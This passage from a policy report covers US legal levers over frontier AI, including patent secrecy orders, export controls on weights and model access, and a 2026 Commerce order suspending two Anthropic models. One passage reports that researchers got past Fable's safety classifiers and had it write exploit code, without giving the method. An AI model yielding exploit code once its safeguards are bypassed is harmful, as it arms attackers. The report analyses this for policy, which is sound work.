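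It also published a May 1978 Justice Department opinion that the government had not made public. The department's lawyers had concluded that the munitions rules were unconstitutional where they required researchers to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. They thought review before publication might be lawful if it had precise standards and procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed with the opinion, and a federal appeals court had since upheld the same rules in a case about missile parts. But the court had read the rules narrowly, and the Justice Department did not think the decision settled whether they were constitutional when applied to ideas.

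Whether secrecy orders on private inventors are constitutional is still unsettled. Nestor argues that they may be unlawful prior restraints, and that inventors struggle to get a ruling because the government can lift an order before a court decides. Davida and Nicolai both had their orders lifted without a court ruling, so they had little reason to challenge the law afterward.

### Voluntary review

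Inman wanted a new arrangement with researchers and suggested that a board with members from both sides judge sensitive work. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered a compulsory system, which the NSA supported, but rejected it. Its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed.

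In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. The NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when submitting them to a journal. It would reply promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or accept the result.

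Davida was the only member to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge about real code systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. The House committee had already worried that the group was accepting the NSA's claims about the danger without evidence.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers in this way, according to Wallerstein. That is a respectable number in a field that produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA raised concerns about two of the 46, and both sides were satisfied with the outcome, so the scheme could have changed very little of what people published.

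The NSA got more from its dealings with the NSF. It saw applications for cryptography grants before the foundation decided on them, and it started its own unclassified grant programme. In 1980 it objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, and suggested they ask the NSA for money instead. The NSF funded both anyway, but Adleman's grant required him to show the foundation any results that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version.

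The agency still worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might get through review and could do more damage than all the others together. Its influence was also weakening for reasons that review could not fix. Researchers had already circulated the main ideas, and the press sided with the inventors. Businesses starting to send money and records electronically needed good encryption, so secrecy also harmed national security. In the 1990s the government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list.

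### Patents and trade secrets in AI

An AI developer can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Frontier developers reveal little about how they train their best models and protect much of this information as trade secrets, which they don't have to disclose to a patent examiner. The Army also chose not to file in 1937, when it decided that two inventions by the codebreaker William Friedman were too important for even a secret patent application. Applying abroad first doesn't avoid the act, however, because a developer generally needs a licence to file a foreign application for an invention made in the United States, and it can lose the American patent if it files without one.

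The act applies even less readily to model weights. A patent application has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and a developer can do this for a training method without disclosing any weights. A secrecy order would stop the developer from disclosing the method, but would not obviously stop it from releasing a model trained that way, unless people could work out the method from the model.

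Secrecy orders can also come too late, because American law lets inventors publish an invention up to a year before they apply for a patent. Nestor argues a patent reform that took effect in 2013 made this easier. AI researchers often put their papers online as soon as they finish them. Nestor would narrow the one-year allowance for inventions that receive secrecy orders, but only if the government also gave inventors better warning of which subjects are sensitive.

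The act is therefore a bigger risk for a start-up that needs patents to attract investors than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Would voluntary review suit AI?

Wallerstein warned that the scheme for reviewing cryptography papers might not work in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. The NSA used cryptography every day, so it could judge the papers, few of which caused problems.

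Some of this is true of frontier AI. Only a handful of American companies train frontier models, so officials can brief most of them together, as they did on the voluntary testing framework in August 2026. The NSA also knows a lot about hacking and could judge a paper on how models break into networks, but it has much less experience with biology.

Although the companies are few, they employ thousands of researchers, who often change jobs. A voluntary review would miss any American university or open-model developer that stayed out. It would also miss most foreign laboratories, as would a born-secret law for AI.

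Taking part would also be a greater burden for a company than it was for a cryptographer in 1981, who showed the NSA only what he was about to publish. A review limited to papers would burden an AI developer just as little, but it would miss methods the company never plans to publish. If the review covered those methods, the company would be giving the government some of its most valuable secrets.

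Refusing is also harder for AI developers than it was for professors. Davida could criticise the NSA in public and keep his university job, but a developer that sells to the Pentagon and needs the Commerce Department's goodwill has much more to lose. Davida's fear of compulsion therefore applies more strongly to companies. The 1981 scheme let authors appeal to a committee on which the NSA's appointees were a minority, but Executive Order 14409 gives developers no similar appeal.

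Reviewers would also struggle to recognise an important breakthrough. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper about machine translation. An NSA reviewer would probably have seen the work as only an improvement in translation software and approved the paper.

A review like the one in 1981 is more likely to work if it covers a narrow subject, such as methods for getting a model to attack the control systems of power stations. Relatively few teams work on this, the NSA could judge the papers, and the review would delay most authors by only a few weeks.

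## Export controls on models and model weights

A developer can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent, but export law applies even to developers that have never dealt with the government. It covers any controlled item they send abroad and any controlled technology they reveal to a foreign national. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

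### Two sets of rules

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other military items.

| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS); the Defense, State and Energy departments help review licence applications | The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls; the Defense Department must agree to additions to the list |
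| What the list covers | Sensitive dual-use items, such as advanced chips; most other American goods are subject to the rules but face few restrictions | 21 categories of military items, with related software, data and services |
| Licensing | Depends on the item, destination, customer and use; most exports need no licence | Almost every export needs a licence or a specific exemption, and manufacturers must register even if they export nothing |
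| Foreign staff | Officials consider a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Officials consider every citizenship the person holds or has held |
| Published information | Exempt, with a few exceptions | Exempt, but the State Department has claimed the power to stop people from publishing it in the first place |
| Judicial review | Congress exempted Commerce's decisions from the usual statute for challenging agencies; people can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or broke the Constitution | Courts cannot review a decision to put an item on the list; constitutional claims remain |

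Under both regimes, a company can export something without sending it out of the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export". An engineer on a work visa counts as a foreign person, but the bureau's *Deemed Exports* excludes citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees.

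Suppose that engineer was born a Chinese citizen and is now a citizen only of Canada. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, showing her controlled technology would count as an export to Canada under the EAR, and to both Canada and China under the ITAR. The State Department's policy is to deny licences for China, so she could probably work on a dual-use item but not on a munition.

### How an item changes regime

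The State Department decides whether an item is a munition, and a company that is unsure can ask it for a ruling. State can add an item to the munitions list if the item gives a "critical military or intelligence advantage". Removing an item takes longer because the president has to notify Congress at least 30 days beforehand.

Congress moved commercial satellites onto the munitions list in 1999, after a scandal over American companies that had shared technical information with China following failed rocket launches. European manufacturers then advertised satellites free of ITAR parts, and American ones complained of lost sales. Congress relented, and in 2014 State returned most commercial satellites to Commerce's control. They are now in the "500 series", one of the groups of former munitions that Squire Patton Boggs' *ITAR Handbook* (2023) covers.

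Encryption changed export-control lists only once, when it moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Before then, the State Department licensed its export as a weapon. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. It told him the program was a munition, and he sued in 1995. The department let anyone export the book *Applied Cryptography*, which contained source code, but required a licence to export a disk containing the same code.

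In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that Bernstein's source code was speech, and later that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Between the two rulings, President Clinton issued Executive Order 13026 of 15 November 1996, under which encryption software moved to Commerce's list (Code of Federal Regulations, 2001). Commerce still required licences for much of it, so Bernstein continued his case and won again, before Patel in 1997 and by 2–1 in an appeals court in 1999. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. Commerce then loosened the rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and Patel dismissed the case in 2003.

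Bernstein's victories therefore left no binding precedent, though they probably helped persuade the government to relax its rules. Two details of the 1996 transfer matter for AI. Clinton directed Commerce to control encryption software for what it does rather than as "technology". Commerce also wrote a special definition of "export" for encryption, which included making a program available for foreigners to download. Commerce has no equivalent definition for the use of an AI model.

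### A rule for weights that Commerce never enforced

In January 2025, during the Biden administration's last week, the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling the export of model weights. The rule created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. It required a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world, with exceptions mainly for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. The rule did not cover open models. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain a model's distribution once its weights are public.

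Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. The announcement seems to have stopped enforcement of the rule but left its text in place. Reddie described 4E091 as unenforced in June 2026, and so did the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

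Even if 4E091 had been enforced, it would not have stopped foreigners from using Claude or ChatGPT over the internet, because it controlled model weights and customers of these services never receive the weights.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos fewer safeguards and offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable was for the public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests.

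Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's concerns reached the White House. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export.

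A letter from Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain the danger. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Anthropic shut both models down that night.

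Commerce had used is-informed letters before, mostly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that such letters often come before a broader public rule but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. He let Anthropic give Mythos to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the export controls on Fable. The government released the less protected model first, which makes some sense because it knew who would be using Mythos.

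Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had by then agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. In a post on X reported by Fortune (2026), he wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Other developers can't tell from this what standard they would have to meet.

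Beyond Lutnick's three conditions, Anthropic promised to give government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign its own technical staff to work with government evaluators, and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research. Some of this work was already under way, but Anthropic expanded it while Lutnick could still reimpose the controls. The order did not make Fable secret or give the government any rights in it, but findings from the new joint research could meet the ownership test for classification. The order's restriction on customers may therefore have led to more national-security work inside the company.

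### Two provisions, each with a gap

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code lets Commerce control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The interim controls it allows include informing a company that it needs a licence.

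Section 744.22 fits the danger reasonably well. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the provision covers particular countries and uses, and a Canadian programmer writing legal software has no connection to Chinese military intelligence.

Section 4817 has no such limit, but it applies to technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process with public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two House members from each party asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Their 12 questions also covered the evidence, whether other models had the same capability, and who decided when to restore access.

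Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to, because is-informed letters follow a different procedure from licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). That is a fair answer under section 744.22, but it doesn't address section 4817, which has its own process. Neither provision clearly supports what Lutnick did, because section 744.22 is too narrow for a worldwide ban and section 4817 requires a step that Commerce seems to have skipped.

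### Is using a model an export?

Commerce also had to treat using a model as an export. For a foreigner inside the United States, that treatment depends on whether Anthropic "releases" technology when it lets him use Fable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of either. A person who asks Fable to fix a spreadsheet sees an answer, but not the model's weights, design or source code.

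BIS's past statements support Anthropic's position. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that giving someone remote use of software, without transferring the technology or source code, is not an export. In 2016 it added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. Universities apply a similar rule to laboratory equipment. The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* tells researchers that a foreign colleague in the United States can operate EAR-controlled equipment without an export licence, but may need one to see the technology behind it.

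The best counterargument is that access may eventually give away the technology if a foreign laboratory can copy much of Fable by asking it millions of questions, a process called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, responds with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to source code. The analogy is good, though distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering. But distillation takes a very large number of queries, so the risk justifies restricting suspicious accounts much better than it justifies barring a Canadian from asking a single question.

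The Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could use the exemption for published software, since Fable was widely available. That argument is weaker, because Anthropic never published the weights. But if Commerce argued that every user receives the model's technology, Anthropic could answer that it had offered that technology to anyone who opened an account.

### Weights, outputs or access

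What Commerce was controlling also matters. The table shows how three possible controls would affect a programmer in Toronto who asked Fable to correct an error in a contract database.

| Controlled item | Effect on the programmer | Fit with the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | None, because they stay on the company's servers | Good, though Commerce would still have to show why the weights need a licence |
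| Certain outputs | None, because a database repair is not sensitive | Possible for a narrow set of answers |
| Access to the model | She loses the model completely | Poor under existing rules |

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the weights the easiest of the three to fit into export law. A control on weights would mostly affect foreign staff at the developer. Rozenshtein warns that it could keep out researchers needed to fix a dangerous fault. In the longer term, it would make it harder for American companies to hire foreign talent.

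He also thinks some outputs could qualify as controlled technology. The EAR defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Commerce already lists some software for delivering hacking tools and the technology for developing them, with exceptions for people who report vulnerabilities. If Fable gave a foreign spy instructions for building such a tool, Anthropic might have exported controlled technology. A control on those answers would be much easier to defend than a ban on the whole model.

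But Lutnick named the models themselves and did not list any forbidden outputs. Mayer Brown adds that he didn't identify any controlled item that the models are "required" for developing, producing or using. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, so its drafters could not have had Fable in mind.

Commerce could write a clearer rule. Mayer Brown suggests using ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the main list. Commerce used it in January 2020 to control software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. For frontier models, Commerce could publish which technical features make a model need a licence, so every developer would face the same rule.

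### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made the fullest public case for the government. He said that a trusted partner had shown that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and reach a "cyber weapon", that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Kessler told Congress that the government based its decision on its own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon.

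Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later tested eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and one of Anthropic's own small models, on the exploit from Amazon's report. All eight could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. If the results are right, foreign hackers could get elsewhere whatever the ban denied them.

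The government could make a better argument than the one Sacks made. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so the classifiers are a large part of what keeps the public from using Mythos' hacking abilities. A harmless bypass found within days of release might suggest that someone would soon find a serious one. Anthropic replies that it deliberately set the classifiers to block many safe requests, and that Amazon's method got only such requests through. Its new classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses more ordinary coding requests. Officials with access to both models could have tested which side was right, but the government has not published any results that would settle the question.

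Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes officials' choice between controlling only models that add to what an adversary can already do and controlling any model with a dangerous capability. The narrower approach avoids pointless restrictions but may come too late, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. The broader one is easier to administer but could cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer also mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Such access would help explain the order, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

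The way Commerce acted is harder to defend than its decision to act. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban hampered defensive work, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). At the July hearing, Rep. Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler told another member that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. That may be true in general, but private letters are also regulation, and developers can't plan for them.

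Some critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Hegseth's public delight at the order was consistent with that suspicion. However, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month, so it wasn't worried only about Anthropic. A more convincing explanation is that officials wanted developers to cooperate with the testing system in Executive Order 14409. That system is voluntary, but according to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS could restrict the models of developers that didn't follow its process.

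### The lawsuit and the bill in Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. The company, which had Canadian developers working from Canada, called the harm from losing Fable "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, it argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that no existing control classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model.

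Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's law firm, Spencer Fane. The restriction ended before a judge decided the main question, as happened with the secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai.

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce clearer authority. Its sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they aren't allowed to buy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring (2026), and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still not law on 25 June, when the advocacy group FDD Action urged Congress in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) to pass it.

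Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it used. During the House debate, Rep. Gabe Amo said existing law did "not explicitly cover" remote access, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The government could answer that Congress often passes laws to clarify powers an agency already has. Courts also give little weight to bills that haven't passed. BIS's advisory opinions, which it had left on its website, are better evidence for the critics.

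The House text would provide much of the authority needed for another order like the one in June. It covers access to an item over a network by "a foreign person", if the Commerce Secretary decides that using the item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. One supporter told the House that "foreign person" meant people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the definition names no countries. The Senate version is narrower. It covers cloud infrastructure that gives access to items on Commerce's list, according to PRIA's *Remote Access Security Act*, a summary of the bill. Renting chips counts as using infrastructure, but using a finished chatbot normally doesn't, so a Senate-style law might not cover Fable.

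### If a model were a munition

The government could also try to put a frontier model on the munitions list. Nobody seems to have seriously proposed this in the June dispute. Lutnick relied on Commerce's powers, and Reddie mentions the ITAR only as a law that "may also be relevant". A formal proposal would normally be a draft State Department rule or a bill in Congress.

A general-purpose model doesn't fit the existing list well. Category XI covers military electronics, including some software "specially designed" for intelligence purposes, and Category XIII includes military cryptographic systems. But the ITAR generally doesn't treat software as specially designed if its maker developed it for both military and civilian products. Fable probably wouldn't qualify, though a version built only to break into foreign military networks might. State could instead use Category XXI, which lets it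 control an unlisted article until it amends the proper category.

If State listed a whole frontier model, its developer would need approval before foreign staff could work with the weights. Commerce also required this in June but lifted the requirement for Mythos within two weeks. Under the ITAR, the developer might need separate approvals for different employees and projects. Anyone who had ever been a Chinese citizen would probably have to leave the work unless they were now an American citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so some teams would lose essential people.

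Munitions status would also solve most of Commerce's problem with remote use. The ITAR controls "defence services", which include helping a foreign person use a munition. If Anthropic ran a listed model for a German bank, State could call that a defence service without showing that the bank had received any technology. Anthropic would need government approval to serve the bank, and it could hardly get approvals for millions of ordinary users. It would probably have to stop offering the model abroad and check the nationality of users in the United States. As with satellites, foreign businesses would then have a strong reason to buy from someone else.

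Open weights would be the hardest case for export controls because, under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, published software is normally outside the EAR. But Commerce can write exceptions. Under the rule's text on CustomsMobile, computer files for making guns stay controlled even after someone posts them online, if a machine can use them directly to produce the weapon. Commerce could try to write a similar exception for the weights of a dangerous model.

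The gun files had been under the ITAR before. In 2013 the State Department told the company Defense Distributed to remove its designs for a printable plastic pistol while officials decided whether they were munitions data. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies stayed online. To avoid the same problem with a model, State would have to act before the developer published the weights, and it would then face the prior-restraint argument that Bernstein won in the lower courts. The government might do better than it did against Bernstein if judges accept Mark and Scher's view that weights are closer to machine instructions than to speech.

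## How much frontier AI activity passes through these routes

The share of frontier AI activity that passes through these routes could be under 1% or about 80%, depending on what we count. Government agencies account for very little of the leading developers' revenue and probably use very little of their computing power, but four of the five leading American developers have put a model on a classified network or agreed to do so. Most routes involve something small, such as a copy of a model or a few engineers' time, although the June 2026 export order took two whole models off the market.

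These figures are compatible. If an agency runs a model on a few hundred chips while the developer serves millions of customers with the same weights, that model counts fully in a list of models used for classified work but hardly at all in a measure of computing power.

Neither the developers nor the government publish these shares, so the estimates below combine public figures with assumptions. "Calculated" marks original arithmetic.

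| What we count | Formula | Main inputs | Calculated share, late 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Income from defence and intelligence use ÷ total revenue | OpenAI's Pentagon agreements; Anthropic's share prospectus | 0.1–2%, probably under 1% | Medium |
| Computing power | Power used for classified work and tests ÷ power in developers' data centres | Laboratory machines; assumed size of classified clouds | 0.05–1% | Low |
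| Staff | Cleared staff who do classified work ÷ all staff | Anthropic's revenue per employee; assumed number of cleared staff | 0.5–3% | Low |
| Leading models, by developer | Developers with a classified deployment or agreement ÷ the five leading developers | Pentagon and laboratory announcements | 80% (four of five) | High for agreements, lower for models in use |

### Revenue

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon has a ceiling value of $200 million. The company's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion. In September 2026 Axios cited unnamed sources who put annualised revenue near $70 billion, a less certain figure. The table divides four possible measures of Pentagon income by each revenue figure.

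| Pentagon income | Share of $20 billion (calculated) | Share of $70 billion (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole ceiling in one year: $200 million | 1% | 0.3% |
| The ceiling spread over two years: $100 million a year | 0.5% | 0.14% |
| 8% of the ceiling, spread over two years: $8 million a year | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Known obligations, treated as one year's income: $5.5 million | 0.03% | 0.008% |

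The agreements run for two years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*, so dividing the whole ceiling by one year's revenue overstates the share. Breaking Defense noted that the agreements reach their full value only if the Pentagon exercises all its options. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reports that the four developers would compete for task orders, which are individual assignments under a broader agreement, so one developer could win most of the work.

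The 8% comes from *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), which found that agencies had obligated $7.2 billion on AI contracts with a potential value of $91.8 billion. OpenAI's known obligations are lower still, at about $2 million from the Pentagon's AI office and $3.5 million from Cyber Command.

The known contract obligations cover only part of the business. Public contract databases leave out classified contracts, and OpenAI and the Pentagon have not published a value for their February 2026 agreement on classified networks. When an agency buys a model through Amazon or Palantir, the record may name only the reseller.

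Revenue also understates some use because of low prices. In 2025 Anthropic offered federal agencies a year of Claude for $1, and OpenAI and Google announced similar discounts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC, warning China is ‘moving even faster’*. An Anthropic executive said that hundreds of thousands of government workers were already using Claude. An agency could use a model heavily under such a deal and add almost nothing to the developer's revenue.

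Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing is a better check than the contract records. Government agency contracts account for less than 1% of the company's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If that refers to 2025, when revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, it works out to less than $46 million. The figure includes civilian agencies, so the defence share is presumably smaller. By contrast, the company estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

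The prospectus figure may still exclude government sales made through other companies. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If 2% of those sales went to defence and intelligence users, and Anthropic did not count them as agency contracts, including them would raise the government share by about 0.9 percentage points (calculated).

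Anthropic gave a higher estimate when it sued over the Pentagon's supply chain designation. It told the court that "hundreds of millions of dollars" in 2026 revenue from its Defense Department work alone might be at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $16.8 billion in the third quarter, a figure that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes from Bloomberg. If the fourth quarter matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion. "Hundreds of millions", taken as $200 million to $900 million, would be 0.4% to 1.8% of that (calculated).

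That projection was probably somewhat high. Anthropic had an interest in showing the court a large loss, and it made the projection after a month of unusually fast growth. Its head of public sector said that recurring revenue from government customers had grown fourfold between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse*. The Pentagon then stopped much of this growth. The projection is still the best evidence that defence sales could have passed 1% of Anthropic's revenue in 2026.

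xAI depends more on the government than OpenAI does, but its share is harder to calculate because it is now part of SpaceX. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Inside SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the AI business, which includes the social network X, at 17% of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025. That is about $3.2 billion, so the Pentagon ceiling, spread over two years, would be about 3% of it (calculated). The US government accounts for a fifth of the whole company's revenue, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so the 20% figure tells us very little about Grok.

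### Federal contracts and budget requests

Government figures for "AI spending" are much larger than any of these sums, but they mostly measure things other than frontier AI work. Denford and colleagues found 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This method misses a contract that calls a chatbot "software" and includes one for a drone with an AI component. Their count also does not separate out frontier developers.

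Denford and colleagues conclude that the Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of federal AI spending, but that figure is its share of the contracts' potential value, most of which the government has not committed. Obligations were 74% of potential value in their 2022 data, 15% in 2024 and 8% in 2026 (calculated). Agencies are signing contracts that leave far more room for later spending, so the headline totals are becoming a poorer measure of what they actually spend.

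The Pentagon's budget requests raise similar problems:

| Request | Amount | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| AI and autonomy, fiscal year 2026 | $13.4 billion | Mostly unmanned vehicles, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones |
| Autonomy, drones and logistics, 2027 | $53.6 billion | Drone platforms and supplying forces under attack |
| AI and joint command and control, 2027 | $58.5 billion | Includes $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal" |
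| AI Arsenal initiative, 2027 | $29.5 billion | Government-owned supercomputers and secure data centres |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, 2027 | $4.2 billion | A new procurement line |

Drones accounted for 70% of the Pentagon's $13.4 billion request for AI and autonomy in fiscal year 2026 (calculated from figures in CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025)). The $53.6 billion that DefenseScoop (2026) reported for 2027 is also mainly for machines that fly, sail or drive. Some of these may use a language model, but spending on their motors and airframes is not spending on frontier AI.

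The last three requests probably overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. MeriTalk gives the $46 billion total for the arsenal, and DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives the $29.5 billion figure. All $4.2 billion for the new procurement line depends on Congress passing a separate budget reconciliation bill, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. The line had no funding in 2025 or 2026.

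### Computing power

The national laboratories' machines are small compared with the largest private sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated xAI's Colossus 2, the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Venado, which runs OpenAI's o3 for weapons scientists, has 2,560 chips. If each chip uses about a kilowatt, including cooling, Venado would draw about 2.5 megawatts, or 0.3% as much as Colossus 2 (calculated).

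El Capitan, which mostly runs weapons simulations, draws about 30 megawatts, or 3% as much power as Colossus 2 (calculated). Solstice, the planned open-science machine, would need 16% to 21% as much as Colossus 2 (calculated).

Classified clouds are the biggest unknown because their operators don't publish how much power they use for AI. If they use 5 to 50 megawatts for frontier models, and the leading developers have 5 to 15 gigawatts running in total, then the classified share, including Venado, is between 0.05% and 1% (calculated). The developers' total is a rough guess, though Business Standard reported that Anthropic alone had commitments for 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity by early 2026.

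Use of GenAI.mil, an unclassified system, suggests that 50 megawatts is a generous guess. DefenseScoop reported that 1.3 million people used it in its first five months and sent "tens of millions" of prompts. That is very light use, between one and three prompts a week per user (calculated). But users had also set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents, and running an agent for hours takes far more computing than answering a question. Classified users might also rely on the models more heavily.

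Anthropic's accounts lead to a similar estimate. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. If government customers used computing in proportion to what they paid, they accounted for less than $90 million of that (calculated). Discounted licences would make the true figure higher.

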